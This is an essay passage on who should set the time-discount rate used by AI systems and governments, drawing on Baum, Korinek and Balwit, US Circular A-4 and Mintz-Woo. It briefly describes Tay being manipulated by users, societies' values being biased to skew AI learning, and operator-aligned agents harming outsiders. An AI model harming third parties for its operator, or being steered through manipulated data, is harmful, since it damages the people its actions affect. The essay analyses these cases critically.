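Some AI researchers hope to avoid choosing values by having a system learn them from society. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) examines two versions. In "bottom-up" ethics, a system learns from the people it interacts with. In "coherent extrapolated volition", which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, a superintelligent system works out what people would want if they were as intelligent as it is, and acts on that.

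Baum finds that designers of such systems face the same decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation. They must make these decisions before the system learns anything, so they can't "let the AI figure it out". He compares this with American women gaining the vote when men voted to give it to them, since somebody had already decided who could take part in that decision.

Time preference is one of Baum's main examples. People tend to value future generations less than the present one, so a system that learns only from living people will probably do the same, and more data from the same people would not correct this.

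Choosing how to measure people's values is just as hard to leave to the system. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would travel quickly, while one that gave her a questionnaire would save energy. Both methods are easy to build, and each arguably reveals what she really values. As evidence that the choice matters, Baum cites a study in which self-driving cars' energy use per mile varied by 13 percent depending on their programming.

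A designer could instead try to measure what people would want after careful reflection, which might remove impatience that people themselves regret. But the designer has to decide how long the reflection lasts and whether people reflect alone or in groups, which can lead to groupthink. Reflection can also produce alarming conclusions. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after much thought that having children is wrong, a view that implies humanity should die out.

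Aggregation went badly wrong with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to learn from Twitter users. A vocal minority taught it obscenities by writing to it repeatedly. A system that learned δ this way would get its value mainly from its most active users.

Designers may combine people's views without noticing. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that attempts to align AI with human values often combine views implicitly. Training on people's choices between pairs of answers is a likely example, and it can sideline a patient minority.

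Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could bias an AI system by manipulating the values of the society it learns from. For instance, an industry that profits from a high discount rate could pay for advertising that makes the distant future seem unimportant. A popular AI assistant could have a similar effect without anyone intending it, if its advice made users less patient and its developer then trained the next version on their views.

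### What a descriptivist can still say

Kelleher thinks a descriptivist who ranks futures by the present generation's preferences has only one viable reply, which is that welfare economics only works out what follows from those preferences and does not try to settle what people owe to later generations.

This is a good reply to Baum as long as the analyst is open about the three decisions. A minister might well want to know which climate policy living people would choose if their savings determined their votes, and could then decide how much that result should matter.

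The argument that a descriptive discount rate only reports savers' preferences is much less useful for an AI system that acts on the rate. A report can describe those preferences without endorsing them, but a system that invests a national fund according to them is carrying them out. Its developer needs a reason why living people's preferences should govern what it does, and the usual reason is an appeal to democracy.

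### The democratic objection

In 2007 Nordhaus accused Stern of adopting "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner" and perhaps "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire", in a passage that the Cato Institute quotes. His tone was sarcastic, but he was making a serious complaint that a few officials in London had chosen values of δ and η that they found ethically persuasive, and used them to say what the whole world should do.

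In 1963, the economist Stephen Marglin wrote that he considered it "axiomatic" that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of people who are now members of the political community. On this view, people who will live in 2126 matter to the government only if its present citizens care about them.

Marglin's principle does not lead to the market rate, and he did not think it did. Suppose each of a million taxpayers would give $100 towards a sea wall for their grandchildren's generation, provided that everyone else did too. Nobody will pay alone, because $100 buys no protection, so their private saving does not reflect this concern. A government that served only those taxpayers would still build the wall.

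Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* replies to the argument from democracy by separating two questions. The first is whether a community is morally justified in caring less about the distant effects of its policies. The second is whether a government should overrule a majority that thinks it is. A commitment to democracy answers only the second. If a majority wanted to wage an aggressive war and cared nothing for the foreigners it killed, the vote would not morally justify its indifference.

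Parfit's distinction shows that a majority can be wrong about δ, but it does not give an economist or an AI developer the right to overrule that majority. Even someone who is certain that δ should be zero needs permission to spend other people's taxes on that basis.

Another weakness of the democratic objection is that the majority excludes the people with most at stake. Future people cannot spend money in markets or vote in elections. Baum notes that many people favour learning values from society because they think individuals should have a say in decisions that affect them. That principle counts against Marglin, since policies on nuclear waste or carbon emissions affect future people, who have no say in them. The economist Arthur Pigou reached the opposite conclusion to Marglin and called government the "trustee for unborn generations as well as for its present citizens".

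Present citizens may also want their government to be more patient than they are. The legal scholar Douglas Kysar points out that democratic governments have traditionally counteracted consumers' impatience, often with popular support. Compulsory pension saving is one example. A person who spends too much each month can still vote for a law that makes everyone save.

John Broome replies to Nordhaus that work like Stern's contributes to democratic debate and does not replace it. An economist who argues publicly for a δ of zero is no more undemocratic than a campaigner who argues for a lower speed limit, because elected politicians can reject the advice.

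If the same δ is hidden inside an AI model that ministries use every day, nobody has the chance to reject it. Nordhaus's complaint therefore applies better to hidden rates than to the rate Stern published and defended.

### Markets as a substitute for votes

Markets have one advantage over other ways of choosing a rate because people back their choices with their own money and so have a reason to think about them. But people with no savings have little influence on the yield of US government bonds, while foreign central banks, which buy the bonds for reasons of their own, have a great deal. The yield therefore doesn't represent the preferences of the American public as a whole.

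The Cato Institute notes that these omissions push the rate in different directions. Including future people would probably lower it, because they would value long-term benefits more than present people do. Including more of today's poor would probably raise it, because they have urgent needs and save less. Nobody can tell from the market rate which correction should be larger.

Experts can also disagree about what rate market data imply. According to the Cato Institute, Nordhaus's recent work uses a preferred rate of 4.5 percent and the Biden administration used 2 percent, although both started from the same US government bond yields. They differed mainly in how they treated risk and uncertainty. A government that promises to follow the market therefore still has to choose whose method to use.

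### What elected governments have done

In the United States, the White House tells agencies how to compare costs and benefits in Circular A-4. Under the 2003 version, agencies were to report results at 3 percent, the average real yield on ten-year government bonds over the previous three decades, and at 7 percent, an estimate of the return on private investment. The Biden administration revised the circular on 9 November 2023. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that the revision dropped the 7 percent rate and set a default of 2 percent for effects up to 2079, falling gradually to 1.1 percent for effects from 2164 to 2172. Officials were to update the rates every three years.

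That update never came. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed regulations from March 2024 and to the remaining final ones from January 2025. The White House rescinded it in February 2025, after President Trump's Executive Order 14192 had brought back the 2003 version. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that, as a result, the Environmental Protection Agency changed the discount rate in its instructions for COBRA, a tool that estimates the health benefits of cleaner air, and removed a link to the guidance that had specified 2 percent.

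| Official US rate | Yearly rate | Value today of $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 circular, based on bond yields | 3% | $50,000 |
| 2003 circular, based on private investment | 7% | $900 |
| 2023 circular, now withdrawn | 2%, falling to 1.1% | more than $135,000 |
| Federal water planning, January 2026 notice | 3.25% | $39,000 |

The higher rates were in use in 2026. The water planning rate comes from the Bureau of Reclamation's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026). The American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026) puts the savings on vehicle technology from repealing federal limits on cars' greenhouse gas emissions at nearly $1.1 trillion, at a 3 percent rate. OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, uses 7 percent to account for their costs. In its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, an ongoing cost of $200 million a year that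 begins in 2027 counts as $163 million in 2024 terms. The office says that this rate does not favour costs over savings, since either may come earlier. That is reasonable for a ledger of costs, but when a rule costs money now and prevents harm in 2100, the costs always come first, so a high rate always makes the rule look less worthwhile.

The social cost of carbon swung even more, from $42 under Obama to $7 or less under Trump and $190 under Biden. At the start of his second term, Trump ordered agencies to stop considering the figure. A regulation that cut emissions at a cost of $50 a tonne and had no other benefits would have counted as worthwhile only under Biden, although it would have protected the same people and prevented the same damage under all three presidents.

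Baum's decisions help explain these changes. The estimate fell from $42 to $7 mainly because the first Trump administration changed standing, counting only damage inside the United States. The later rise came mostly from a lower discount rate. The Biden administration's interim figure, using the Obama-era method, was $51 at 3 percent. When the Cato Institute ran one of the newer models behind the $190 estimate, it got $78 with the assumptions for a 3 percent rate and $183 with those for 2 percent.

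The British Treasury has changed its rate much less. Its 2003 guide to appraising public projects, the Green Book, set a rate of 3.5 percent for the first thirty years and lower rates after that, including 2 percent for years 126 to 200. The Treasury derived the 3.5 percent from the Ramsey rule, using 1.5 percent for time preference and the risk of catastrophe together, an η of 1 and growth of 2 percent. Governments led by both main parties kept that starting rate for two decades, even though it relied on judgments about δ and η. The American rates relied on market data and still changed with the president. Two countries cannot prove much, but their experience counts against the view that market data protect a rate from politics.

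Elected governments still have the strongest claim to choose a rate for public money, because voters can remove them. The Cato Institute suggests that, so far as the 2024 presidential election reflected views on climate policy, American voters implicitly chose a high discount rate. It admits that an election is a blunt way to settle ethical questions. An election is also a poor measure of δ, since someone who worried about petrol prices or doubted the climate models could have voted for Trump while valuing future people's welfare as much as their own. Winning an election therefore gives officials the authority to choose a rate, but they can't infer from the result which rate voters want.

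An elected government's authority to choose the rate has limits. People in Bangladesh, whom American emissions also harm, cannot vote in American elections, and neither can the people of 2126. A rate that changes every four years is also badly suited to an eighty-year project.

Even a government that wants its discount rate to reflect ethics may not know how to set one. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2023), at Columbia University, noted that White House guidance allowed agencies to recognise "specific ethical considerations" in decisions about the far future, but it sympathised with the officials who had to choose a rate based on them.

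### Economists and philosophers

Officials usually turn to experts for the rate. But Arrow and his co-authors wrote in 1996 that economists have "no special claim to professional expertise in questions of ethics". They thought economists could be more useful in working out what different ethical judgments imply. The Cato Institute did this for the social cost of carbon and found that plausible combinations of δ and η gave values from $39 to $279 a tonne.

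Philosophers might seem the obvious people to choose between those combinations. Mintz-Woo (2021), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*, who is a philosopher himself, argues that they are not:

1. δ and η can each take any value in a continuous range.
2. Arguments from moral principles support only a few special values. Impartiality supports a δ of zero. An η of zero means caring only about total consumption, and an infinite η means caring only about the worst-off generation.
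3. No moral principle explains why η should be 2 instead of 1.5.
4. So knowledge of moral theory does not equip someone to choose the values.

Under utilitarianism, for example, people should maximise welfare, but the theory doesn't specify how much welfare an extra $1,000 brings to someone who is already rich. Mintz-Woo also worries that philosophers may find special values such as zero more plausible than they should, just because those are the values they can argue for with their methods.

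The argument is convincing for η but less so for δ, because the impartiality argument supports a value of exactly zero. If the impartiality argument is sound, setting δ doesn't require a theory that can distinguish 1.3 percent from 1.4 percent. The allowance for extinction does need a precise figure, but that figure is a forecast.

Mintz-Woo extends the argument to δ, building on Dasgupta's complaint that Stern chose δ and η by different methods. If an analyst should treat both numbers the same way, and philosophers clearly should not choose η, then philosophers should not choose δ either. Mintz-Woo adds that the two are morally on a par because, for a fixed growth rate and discount rate, anyone who lowers δ must raise η.

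That link holds only while growth stays the same, because if people expect to become poorer, a higher η lowers the discount rate while a higher δ still raises it. The two numbers therefore represent different moral ideas, and moral theory could settle one without settling the other.

Mintz-Woo suggests that the relevant experts may be people who know from experience what happens when the values change. Koopmans, quoted by Nordhaus, similarly warned that it is hard to feel comfortable choosing a rate before knowing what the alternatives imply. This is sensible advice, because someone who thinks an η of 1 sounds moderate may change their mind on learning that it can require people to save 97 percent of their income.

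But the people with this experience are mostly economists who build models, and they also know which values lead to the policies they prefer. Weitzman's suspicion that Stern had worked backwards from his conclusion could apply to any of them. One safeguard would be to have experts choose δ and η by considering pensions, foreign aid and nuclear waste, and commit to their answers before anyone calculates a carbon price.

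Mintz-Woo thinks philosophers could still assess the methods that others use to choose values, and examine the assumptions behind the formula, such as the idea that only welfare matters. Descriptivists also need experts, because people's real preferences about consumption are too complicated for a single constant η to represent, and someone has to judge which approximation is good enough.

### Users, operators and developers

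Most AI systems work for a particular person or organisation, regardless of who has the authority to choose a discount rate for society. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to, and Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, distinguish two meanings of the term. A system is directly aligned if its goals match those of its operator, the person or organisation running it. It is socially aligned if its goals match those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

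In one example, Mark builds a system to keep people using a social network for as long as possible. It works, but it also makes politics much more polarised, and Mark leaves it running. The system is directly aligned but socially misaligned. The same is true of the company agent that discounts at 8 percent and rejects a better lining for a waste store, so that people suffer from a leak sixty years later.

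Better engineering would not help those people, because the agent already does what the company wants. Korinek and Balwit argue that conflicts between an operator and society require governance, including laws and social norms. In the waste example, a regulator could require companies to use a lower rate for harm to outsiders, whatever rate they use for their own money.

Society may not agree on that lower rate. Korinek and Balwit accept that perfect social alignment is unattainable, and that in practice society can rank only some outcomes. A system could still act on the rankings that people share. Suppose people accept any δ from zero to 2 percent. Saving 800 lives a century from now is then better than saving 100 now at every accepted rate, because even at 2 percent the 800 later lives count as about 108. Saving 500 lives a century from now is better than saving 100 now at zero but worse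 at 2 percent, where the 500 count as about 68. The system could choose to save the 800 on its own and refer the choice about the 500 to someone with the authority to make it.

Users have a good claim to set the rate for their own money and lives, but a weaker one when the harm falls on others. In Baum's example of the self-driving car, a design that learns only from its passengers gives no standing to anyone else, including the people who will live with the car's pollution. The passengers' authority to value their own time doesn't imply authority to value a later generation's climate.

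AI developers have a much weaker claim to choose the discount rate than elected governments do, because the public did not choose them and cannot remove them. Their investors and customers are also all alive now. But developers cannot avoid influencing the rate, since they decide what a model learns from and what it does without instructions. Baum considers letting people choose how a system measures their values and points out that designers would still influence the result by choosing the default.

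Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. A general instruction in such a document to avoid harm or care about people would not settle δ, because a model could fully follow it with a δ of zero or 3 percent. Developers who want the public to be able to object would need to state how a model should weigh future people when it has no instructions on this, and publish tests of whether it does so. They could also leave the rate for public decisions to the government concerned. This would limit their power over the future, though they would still choose the default.

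### Citizens' assemblies and representatives of future people

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who hear evidence on a question and discuss it before making recommendations. It suits discounting better than an opinion poll because members have time to gain some of the experience that Mintz-Woo values. They could choose a δ, see what it implies for saving, flood defences and medical research, and revise it.

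The organisers' briefing papers could sway the members as much as the wording of a survey question sways respondents. Baum's warning about groupthink applies too. A government could check for both problems by holding several assemblies with different organisers and comparing their results. If one settled on a δ of zero and another on 3 percent, neither figure would deserve much confidence.

An assembly also has no mandate from voters, so it would be more legitimate advising an elected government than replacing one. For an AI model used worldwide, somebody would first have to decide which countries' citizens to include. The assembly would still exclude future people, and probably children. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15.

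Future people could take part only through representatives, which Baum calls measurement by proxy. This raises the question of how many votes the representatives should have. If 130 million people are born each year for the next thousand years, they will number 130 billion, compared with about 8 billion people alive today. With one vote per person, their representatives would hold about 94 percent of the votes and could demand almost any sacrifice from people living now. A single representative in a parliament of 600 would hardly ever change the result, and any share between these extremes needs its own justification.

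Representatives of people in 2126 would know little about those people's tastes or technology. They would have a better basis for choosing δ, since it is hard to imagine people in 2126 agreeing that their pain matters less because they were born later. But a representative's job is to take one side, and people in 2126 would gain even from unfair sacrifices today, so their representative would be a poor judge of how much the present should give up.

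This suggests giving representatives the power to challenge a rate but not to set it. For example, a representative could require a ministry, or the developer of an AI system that advises it, to publish what the calculation for a major decision gives with δ set to zero, alongside the official figure. Ministers could still choose the higher rate, but they would have to explain publicly why they had given later people less weight. However, living people would appoint the representative, and a government that disliked the challenges could abolish the post.
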